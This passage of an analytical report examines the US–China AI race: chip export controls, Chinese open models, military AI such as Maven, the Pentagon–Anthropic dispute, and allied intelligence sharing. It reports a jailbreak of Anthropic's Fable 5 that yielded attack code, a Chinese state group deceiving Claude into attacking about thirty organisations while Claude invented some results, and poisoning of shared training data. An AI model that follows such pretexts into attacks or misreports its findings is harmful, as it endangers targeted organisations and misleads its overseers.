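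Renting chips abroad almost certainly helps Chinese companies. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia on hardware they couldn't import. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of each model's training took place abroad, so it is unclear how much renting helps.

CSIS argued that China could keep up by concentrating its chips in one laboratory. At the end of 2024, five American developers were on course to have the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s, about 30 times the capacity that Beijing planned for its national computing network. China would therefore have had to pool its chips. But the leading Chinese models of 2026 came from several companies, with Z.ai and Moonshot repeatedly overtaking each other. It seems that more than one Chinese company has enough computing power for a competitive training run, and that Beijing has not had to concentrate its chips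 in one laboratory.

Tests measure what a model can do once, so they also miss some effects of scarce computing power, such as limits on how many people can use the model. In January 2026 Z.ai limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing power. Low prices don't prove that chips are plentiful, because prices also depend on the model's design and the company's profit margin. Using advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

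### Whether the controls made Chinese AI efficient and open

Critics of the controls say that chip scarcity led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently and to share their models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this in research papers and on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers shifted more than researchers elsewhere towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and adapting them efficiently.

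Jin and colleagues counted forks on GitHub, the copies developers make of a project to work on it. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose around major American policy events, by 0.143 per project on the Chinese side and by 0.012 on the American side. The difference was largest around export controls on chips.

Comparing the two countries removes the effect of events that influenced both equally, such as the release of a popular model, but not the effect of changes that mainly affected China. ChatGPT, released nearly two months after the first controls, was never officially available there, and in 2024 OpenAI also blocked Chinese developers from building on its models. Both restrictions gave Chinese programmers a reason, unrelated to chips, to use open models. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association.

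The claim is more convincing for efficiency than for openness. A developer short of chips gains directly from a method that needs fewer, and DeepSeek's work on the slow links between H800 chips is a clear example. But American companies also want more efficient methods, and they can apply whatever DeepSeek publishes to far more chips.

Companies have older and more ordinary reasons to release models openly than a shortage of chips. Beijing was already promoting open collaboration in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy. Publishing weights also helps a lesser-known company win users who might not trust a Chinese service with their data. Meta published its Llama models even though it had plenty of chips.

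A shortage of chips may still have made releasing models openly more attractive to Chinese developers, because other companies then supply the chips to run them. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai could not easily have found that capacity at home. But a company that runs someone else's free model can keep the revenue, which Chinese developers need to pay for their next model.

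Releasing open models has won Chinese developers influence abroad. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar rates, although American patents hardly ever mention them. The strongest American developers keep their best models closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Export controls can't explain Ergo's lag, because Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can pay for.

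### Whether the gap will grow

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that rising training costs would soon leave fewer developers near the frontier. Almost two years later, that has not happened, but the gap hasn't clearly closed. Epoch AI measured an average lag behind the frontier of three months in October 2025 and four in 2026. In hacking, the lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and UK AISI says it has "broadly held" since.

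Cloutier and colleagues are more impressed by how quickly open models catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models matched the first leading closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the current era of AI agents. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend. American companies had also released better models by the time the open ones arrived, so a shorter catch-up time doesn't mean that China is about to draw level.

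The hardware gap could soon have a larger effect. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, about 60% of the world's stock is less than a year old. If China received no new chips for a year, its share would fall from 10% to about 4%. China will get some new chips from Huawei and smugglers, but its 2026 stock still includes many that Nvidia sold it legally, and those will make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year.

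IFP calculated that without chip sales to China or smuggling, American companies would gain 21 times as much new computing power as Chinese ones in 2026. If total stocks ever reached that ratio, the same calculation would put Chinese models about 16 months behind, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. The limits on renting chips abroad, which start to affect existing customers in February 2027, should provide a better test than past data. If rented chips have kept Chinese models close, Chinese models trained after the limits take effect should fall further behind.

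## Who can put frontier models to military use

American models lead Chinese ones by roughly three to ten months, but a lead helps an army only if its forces can get the models and connect them to their own data. American forces spent much of 2026 replacing the model they relied on most, after the Pentagon fell out with its developer, Anthropic. That June, a government order cut allies off from two of the strongest American models for almost three weeks. The Chinese military can download the best Chinese open-weight models at any time, but it needs chips to run them.

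### What American forces use

The Maven Smart System is the main AI system in American intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on the project first but did not renew its contract in 2018, after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then took over.

Maven uses small image-recognition models to mark vehicles, launchers and buildings in pictures, and a large language model, which Palantir added later, to summarise reports for analysts. Ordinary software puts the results on a map and passes each target from the person who finds it to the unit that attacks it. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

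Much of Maven's reputation comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed it with technology companies during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco describes this work in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The corps became as efficient at targeting as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell reputed to be the best in American history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, while the corps needed only 20 soldiers, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance.

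The staffing comparison is between an exercise and a real war, two decades apart. Much of the reduction in staff probably came from replacing phone calls and manual steps with shared software, which doesn't require AI. Maven's image recognition was still mediocre at the time. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. It did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training images.

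Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days in 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. That is fast adoption by military standards, and it is hard to reconcile with Ding and Dafoe's expectation that AI's main military effects will take decades.

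The strike count is weaker evidence than it sounds. It works out at about 14 targets an hour, but nobody has published how many Maven identified correctly, or how many the same forces would have hit without it. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey counted roughly 40,000 strikes on Iraqi forces in six weeks of 1991, long before Maven. (Aircraft may strike one target several times, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.)

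Stanley attributes part of the gain to soldiers who rebuilt their procedures around the software. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a set of case studies from 2026, also recommends giving software engineers more feedback from operations. Stanley is less satisfied with logistics, saying the Pentagon is "not good at" connecting its supply data back to the factories, which it would need for a war lasting several months. Ding and Dafoe expected some of AI's largest military benefits to come in logistics.

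The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified service for everyday office work, in December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and Grok and ChatGPT joined at the end of August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home achieved as much as four hours on government computers, where the official could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The service's staff had taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July 2026, so the tools may vary between users. If a twelvefold difference is close to typical, the military loses far more from the way it installs models than it would from using a model a few months old.

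Computing power is also one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund its AI Arsenal programme, which would build government-owned data centres and put smaller, container-sized ones near the front. America's sevenfold advantage over China in computing power consists mostly of commercial chips, which can train the general models the military buys but can't be used for much of its classified work.

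### Who sets the terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks, where it ran inside Maven. Months of renegotiating the terms ended badly.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that both categories had wide grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each case or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), the case for Anthropic's limits is that surveillance law was written without AI in mind. The Pentagon may already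 collect people's social media posts and gun permits, and AI could search such records on a scale that the law's drafters did not foresee.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, giving the military six months to switch. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no authority over what contractors did outside their government work.

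The Pentagon could not immediately stop using Claude because it was using the model in its war with Iran. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, which had Claude embedded in it, was suggesting and ranking targets. Scientific American describes Claude's role more narrowly, as summarising information. Stanley said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start the transition away from Claude. Engineers have to remove each connection separately, and any replacement must pass security reviews before it is used on a classified system. Operators also have to learn what mistakes the new model tends to make.

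By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and it had moved all of Maven's work months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had a strong interest in presenting the switch as a success. But if it did go smoothly, Maven's work doesn't depend on one particular frontier model, and a model several months behind might do much of it as well.

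Michael concluded from the dispute that relying on one supplier had been a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon cleared eight companies for its secret and most highly classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that works on open models. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to DW. The National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the agency was looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The agency evidently thought that this task, unlike Maven's, justified using the strongest model despite the ban.

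The courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, which allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

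A single developer can't hold the American military back for long, because replacing Claude took about seven months in the middle of a war. Several developers acting together might, but the eight agreements suggest that most will accept the government's terms.

### Allies and the order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

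Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had caused the alarm by finding a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and all of them could write the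 same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, a Chinese model could give Chinese hackers everything the order withheld.

The legal basis was new as well. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and used it to restrict every foreigner in the world. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

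On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved.

The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while the company was still negotiating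 access for international partners. Allied cyber defenders therefore waited longer than those organisations for the model that would have helped them most.

The reported disruption affected businesses and government offices, not military operations. But Washington did not exempt its closest partners, so allies now have to plan for losing access to a model within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski add that existing business continuity plans did not cover such a case, because the supplier had not failed and could not restore the service.

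Commentators expected the order to help China. *Mythos danger false alarm*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that customers in Europe and Asia are already looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* names Chinese models as the likely beneficiaries. That is plausible for office software. An allied army would have other reasons to hesitate over a Chinese model, although it could download the model and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China.

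### What the Chinese military buys and runs

Most public evidence about the Chinese military's chips comes from procurement notices. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University examined 24 contracts that military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, including Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel. They found no orders for high-end Chinese chips.

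Those purchases were legal, and the later controls did not end them. In January 2024 Reuters reported from tender documents that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close military ties, had bought six of Nvidia's restricted A100s in May 2023 to train a model. A military unit in Wuxi had asked for three A100s and one H100. C4ADS's count of 56 restricted chips in seven months fits this pattern of small orders. The notices leave out secret purchases, however, and a unit that rents computing power from a Chinese cloud company does not need to order chips.

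Chinese military researchers have used open-weight models since before DeepSeek became famous. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue and a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, which can run on a single good graphics card.

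DeepSeek's models then became the favourite. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, while one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters also found 35 recent patent applications from military and defence-linked universities that referred to Nvidia's A100, and 15 to Huawei's Ascend chips.

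This evidence shows strong interest but gives little indication of what Chinese units can do in a war. Tenders show what the military wants to buy, patents describe experiments, and arms makers' claims are advertising. The A100s in the patents may also have been bought before October 2022, while China could still buy them freely. There is no public record of the Chinese military using AI in a way comparable to Maven's use in Iran, where tens of thousands of people depended on the system and could report its faults.

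The evidence is clearer for Chinese state hackers, who used an American model. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in September 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organisations by telling it that it was testing their defences. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. It also invented some results, so people had to check them. Chip controls don't affect this route, which only the developer can close, by detecting and blocking the accounts.

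### How many chips each task needs

Military tasks differ enormously in how much computing they need. The rough calculations below are based on an H100 that runs models at a tenth of its peak 8-bit speed. The large model is taken to be about the size of DeepSeek's V3, which does about 74 billion operations per token. At that rate, one H100 handles about 230 million tokens a day.

| Task | Computing power |
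|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to a vehicle it recognises | One small chip on board |
| Searching 10 million square kilometres of satellite images a day with a small model | Less than 1 H100 |
| Having a large model examine all the same images | About 400 H100s |
| Running an AI agent for each of 100,000 staff | About 4,300 H100s |
| Training a model like DeepSeek V3 in two months | About 2,000 H100s |
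| Training a frontier model | 100,000 H100s or more |

The satellite rows assume images in which each pixel covers half a metre. A detection program typically takes about 100 billion operations to check a square of 640 by 640 pixels. An area of 10 million square kilometres, slightly larger than China, contains almost 100 million such squares. A large model might process each square as 1,000 tokens, which would take 740 times as many operations. The agent row assumes that each agent reads and writes 10 million tokens a day.

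Export controls can hardly affect the first two tasks. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots, has a total processing performance (TPP) of at most 2,200, less than half the limit for chips not meant for data centres. Separate American rules require a licence for many weaker chips if the seller knows the buyer is the Chinese military, but companies sell such modules in large numbers to robot makers and hobbyists. Huawei and other Chinese companies can also make chips good enough for these tasks.

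Running agents takes more computing power, as does combining data from many sensors when large models interpret the results. The controls make both more expensive for China, but 4,300 H100s is only about 0.2% of the computing power inside the country. Beijing can give the military priority, so a shortage would hurt Chinese companies first. Memory is not much of an obstacle either. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and a server with eight of the H20s that Nvidia sold legally has 768 gigabytes.

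For cyber operations, the quality of the model matters more than the number of chips. At the prices UK AISI used, a thousand long hacking attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $1,200, but extra attempts don't help much if the model can't do the hardest step. Kimi K3 never gained full control in the browser test of July 2026. Export controls could hold back Chinese hackers by making it harder for Chinese developers to train better models. But UK AISI's December tests found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at attacking simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, so any delay has been a matter of months.

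The controls therefore affect the Chinese military mainly indirectly, by slowing the training of commercial models. The military uses what DeepSeek or Moonshot releases, and gets it a few months later than it would if those companies had more chips. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia help the military by speeding up that training. The military is very unlikely to send secret radar recordings there to train its own model, so for classified work it is probably limited, like the Pentagon, to computers it can guard.

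The conclusion depends on how much armed forces come to use AI. If each of those 100,000 agents worked all day on plans, code and intercepted messages, and so handled a hundred times as many tokens, they would need about 430,000 H100s, nearly a quarter of the computing power inside China. The military would then be taking chips from the developers whose models it depends on, and the export controls would limit the military directly.

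## What intelligence sharing with allies adds

An army with strong models and enough chips also needs data, such as recent photographs, radar tracks and intercepted signals. The United States collects more of this data than any of its allies, but allies can monitor places and frequencies that the United States covers less well. File formats and secrecy rules affect whether an ally's intelligence reaches the commander who needs it, or an AI system that could learn from it, as much as technology does.

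### One image from satellite to commander

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Note 1/23* (2023) divides intelligence work into tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. For example, a Polish general commanding a NATO force might want to know whether missile launchers have arrived at a base in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

1. Tasking: The general's staff send the question to a collection manager, who looks for a sensor that can answer it. An American satellite will pass over the base first, so the request goes to the United States.
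2. Collection: The satellite photographs the base and transmits the recording to a ground station.
3. Processing: Software turns the recording into a picture and attaches the time and the coordinates.
4. Exploitation, the military word for analysis: An image-recognition model marks six vehicles as possible launchers. An American analyst compares them with older pictures, rejects two and reports that four launchers have arrived.
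5. Releasability: An American official decides who may see the result. A sharp picture reveals how good the satellite is, so the official may release a blurred copy or only the written report. A document marked NOFORN may go to no foreigner, while one marked REL TO may go to the countries listed after it.
6. Dissemination: The released version goes into a shared library, where the general's staff find it and add it to their map.

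AI can greatly speed up the fourth step, but it can speed up the fifth only if officials have written their rules in a form that software can apply. If Poland gets only the written report, its analysts can't check the two vehicles that the American rejected, and it can't use the picture to train a model.

### Exchange by default among five countries

The Five Eyes partnership is based on the 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States, known as UKUSA. It makes the exchange of signals intelligence "unrestricted" unless one side asks to exclude something and the other agrees. The two countries agreed to share intercepted messages, broken codes, translations and the methods behind them. In most other intelligence relationships, each item stays secret until its owner decides to release it.

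The agreement also required both governments to approve giving the material to a third party, according to *Forging a Democratic Decision Advantage* (von Stein and Miner, 2023). Britain and America placed liaison staff in each other's agencies and divided the work. Canada joined the agreement in 1949, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

The exact division of labour remains secret. Von Stein and Miner presume that during the Cold War Canada concentrated on the Soviet Union and parts of China, Australia on South and East Asia, and New Zealand on the South Pacific and Southeast Asia. Britain watched Europe and the western Soviet Union, and the United States took much of the rest. The three smaller partners eventually handled about 30% of Britain's interception and analysis.

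Pine Gap, a ground station in central Australia, is the clearest example of what an ally can add. From 1970 the United States placed Rhyolite satellites about 23,000 miles above the equator to collect signals from Soviet missile tests, radars and telephone links. A satellite over Asia is below the horizon from the American mainland, so the United States needed a ground station elsewhere. Each satellite had a dish roughly 20 metres across. It could listen to only 1,900 square kilometres at once at a frequency of 10 gigahertz, but to 190,000 square kilometres at 1 gigahertz, because the beam was ten times as wide in each direction.

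Geometry is enough to show why a station like Pine Gap is needed, but larger claims about the partnership's value are harder to check. Von Stein and Miner cite people who used Allied signals intelligence in the Second World War and credited it with shortening the war by years, but we can't test how long the war would have lasted without it.

### Standards, networks and shared sensors in NATO

NATO has no general intelligence agency. Each of its 32 members runs its own intelligence system and decides what to share, when and with whom. NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2025) asks members to put a "responsibility to share" ahead of the older rule of telling people only what they need to know. Zuber and Herr point out that doing so remains voluntary.

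In the Kosovo war of 1999, several allies had digital surveillance systems but struggled to exchange the results because they lacked agreed procedures and sufficiently precise formats. *Interoperable Data Distribution Through Coalition Shared Data by Means of Standardization* (Rodenbeck, Haferkorn and Essendorfer, 2024) describes the projects that followed and the standard they produced, NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4559. One part covers stored products such as images and reports, another covers live video and tracks, and a third covers requests for collection. A companion standard, STANAG 4545, sets the format of the image files.

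In the Kaliningrad example, these standards let Polish software send a request that American software can read, and then open the picture it sends back. When the experts who maintain STANAG 4559 make a major change, they prefer to have at least three countries build trial versions and test them against one another. They aim to finish the technical work within three years and publish a new edition within five. AI developers release new models every few months, so a standard that specified how one kind of model describes its output could be out of date before publication. Rodenbeck and colleagues call the long cycle critical, and they expect smaller and more frequent updates.

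Allies also need a network to share the files. NATO's approach, Federated Mission Networking, grew out of problems in Afghanistan. Each country keeps its own classified network and connects it to the others under common rules. According to DVIDS's *Sweden Joins USAREUR-AF Mission Partner Network*, Sweden has been joining the US Army's European network in this way, which would also connect it to many other partners.

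NATO members test their systems together at CWIX, an annual exercise in Poland. The NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* reports more than 30,000 tests of over 600 capabilities. These figures measure effort, not how many of the systems would work together in a war. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly says that a system may transmit data successfully without another country being able to understand, trust and act on it.

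NATO avoids part of the release problem when it owns the sensor. For example, no single government has to release the recordings from the RQ-4D Phoenix surveillance drones that NATO flies from Sigonella in Sicily. The force that operates them was still working towards full capability in 2026, according to Afterburner's *NISRF provides persistent ISR support during NATO’s Neptune Strike 26-3*.

NATO mostly pools satellite capacity that its members already have or can buy. Its main satellite programme, Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space, began with 17 members, including the United States but not Britain. It combines national and commercial satellites into a "virtual constellation" called Aquila. The programme reached its first operational stage on 4 December 2025, according to *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*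 (2025), published by NATO's communications agency, NCIA. Spain became the 19th member in July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Eight NATO allies to create new satellite mega constellation* (2026).

A smaller project, SINBAD, uses daily satellite pictures from the American company Planet Labs to watch for troop, aircraft and ship movements near NATO's eastern border. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026) describes it as a pilot to gather evidence for later decisions. Commercial pictures are easier to share because they reveal nothing about a government's own satellites, though the seller's contract may limit who can use them.

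### NATO's version of Maven

On 25 March 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence software that American forces use. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and is approved to run on NATO's classified network. It accepts models from several developers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026) relays a report in The Times that NATO uses the system to track Russian troops.

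Maven could change how releasability works in practice by having software apply the conditions that countries have long attached to what they share. People have had to remember those conditions themselves. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the system's AI chief, gave an example in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a country provides an image that is "not for targeting", NATO staff can put that condition in the image's metadata, and the software will keep the image out of targeting work. Two further standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, define how to write such labels and bind them to the data. NATO's Maven follows both, according to Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

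In the Kaliningrad case, an American official could release the picture to Polish intelligence analysts but not to the staff who choose targets, and software would enforce that restriction. This might persuade countries to share more, but it can't force them to. Strict enforcement could also keep a picture from someone who urgently needs it.

Colonel Arnel David, who directs the NATO team behind Maven, says it has more than 10,000 users, and that NATO built and deployed over 50 applications on it during 2025. Those figures show that people are adopting the system, but not that NATO now finds targets faster or makes fewer mistakes. David and Lubecke also lead the programme they were describing. According to Janes, Vice Admiral Morley was more cautious, saying that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

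### What AI gains from more partners

Pooling data should help a model cope with unfamiliar terrain and equipment, because it can train on recordings from many countries. Allies can also observe a site more often. If one country's satellites pass over a base every twelve hours, a launcher can arrive and leave between passes. Five countries with that many satellites each, in well-spaced orbits, could reduce the gap to about 2.4 hours. Some partners also contribute different sensors, such as the radar satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE, which can see through cloud.

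Third, allies can check their results against one another's. If two national models each miss 20% of launchers, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 4%. If both were trained on the same American images, they may miss the same launchers, in which case the second model adds little.

Agreement between allies is much weaker evidence when it comes from a single source, whether a person or a training set. Before the Iraq war of 2003, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and Germany passed reports of the interviews to the United States. American analysts relied heavily on these reports without being able to question him directly, and his story was false.

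The three AUKUS partners, Australia, Britain and the United States, have tried sharing algorithms as well as data. All three hunt submarines with the P-8A aircraft, which drops sonobuoys. These floating devices pick up underwater sound and send it back by radio. One aircraft can receive sound from more buoys at once than its crew can easily study. In December 2023 the partners' defence ministers announced that they were putting common AI algorithms on the aircraft to process data from each country's sonobuoys.

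Detecting submarines is a good task for allies to share, because a submarine makes much the same noise in one partner's area as in another's. The AUKUS ministers said the algorithms would improve their ability to hunt submarines, but their statement gave no detection rate and no comparison with crews working without the algorithms. In an earlier AUKUS trial, at Upavon in England in April 2023, the partners exchanged AI models and retrained them while drones were in flight looking for military vehicles. The announcement showed that this could be done, but did not include the models' accuracy.

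American, British, Canadian and Australian forces tested AI for finding mobile missile launchers at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in December 2024. Defense One's *Canada, other allies play a key role in some military AI experiments* quotes American officers who valued the partners' operators and their knowledge of their own regions. The officers reported no gain in speed or accuracy. One said some operators were "a little overwhelmed" because so many tasks still needed a person. Discussions about using the partners' own sensors were at an early stage.

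The US Air Force published results from a 2025 experiment with British and Canadian operators, part of a series called DASH. Teams had to propose solutions to battle-management problems. People typically took about 19 minutes, and assessors judged 48% of their options workable. AI systems were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best system's options were workable.

The Air Force measured these results in a simulation, comparing people against the best of several systems. The results concern planning and are only weak evidence about intelligence sharing. The Air Force did not report running the same problems with and without allied data, which it would have needed to do to measure what the allies added, so there is better evidence that AI helps than that allied data makes it help more.

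Ukraine may soon provide a better test. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let allies train AI models on its combat data from the war. An ally could then train one model with the Ukrainian data and one without it, and compare them on new recordings.

### Why raw data is hard to share

Allies usually exchange finished reports, which leave out most details of how they got the information. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains why such reports suit people better than machines. An image classifier needs large numbers of original pictures, along with technical details such as how strongly a surface reflects different wavelengths. A foreign analyst could use the same details to work out what a satellite can and can't see. Countries are therefore often most reluctant to share the data that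 would most help an ally's AI.

Sharing conclusions without the evidence has caused trouble before. In the winter of 2021–22, the United States and Britain warned allies that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. French and German officials doubted it, partly because they thought Russia would lose too much by invading. General Thierry Burkhard, then the head of the French armed forces, later acknowledged that the Americans had been right. The allies had much of the same information about Russian troop positions but disagreed about what it meant, and a shared image library would not have resolved that disagreement.

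Secrecy rules make sharing intelligence even harder. Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's intelligence policy director, says a combined picture must satisfy 32 national classification systems. Commercial images mostly enter NATO's intelligence systems "through exceptions and workarounds", he told a conference covered by Breaking Defense. Even NATO's Intelligence Fusion Centre, which exists to combine members' reports, has to work around the limits they put on their material.

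France, Germany and the United States also have clashing cloud rules, each requiring a different security certificate for sensitive government data. Zuber and Herr argue that these differences hinder cooperation and don't make anyone safer. That may be too dismissive, because the French certificate is also meant to keep data out of reach of foreign courts, which encryption standards alone don't do.

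An alliance multiplies the problems the United States already has in using its own recordings. When the 2020 article appeared, US forces kept drone video on several separate networks in different formats, and contractors claimed ownership of much of the data from their equipment.

Pooling also creates a weakness. An attacker who can alter training data can teach a model to make chosen mistakes. In one experiment, researchers got a model to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. An enemy of NATO could alter the pictures held by the member with the weakest security, and the error would spread to everyone who used the shared model. Konaev and Chahal suggest training on each country's own computers. This would keep the pictures at home, but altered pictures would still produce harmful changes to the shared model.

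In Lynch's example, two national AI models give a commander contradictory reports. Better documentation of the models' error rates could help the commander combine them. Suppose the commander thinks it equally likely that a launcher is or isn't at the base. Country A's model, which finds 90% of real launchers and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, reports one. That multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9. Country B's model, which finds only 60% of real launchers and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, doesn't report one. That multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.95 = 0.42. Together, the two reports make the odds 3.8 to 1, or a 79% chance that the launcher is there.

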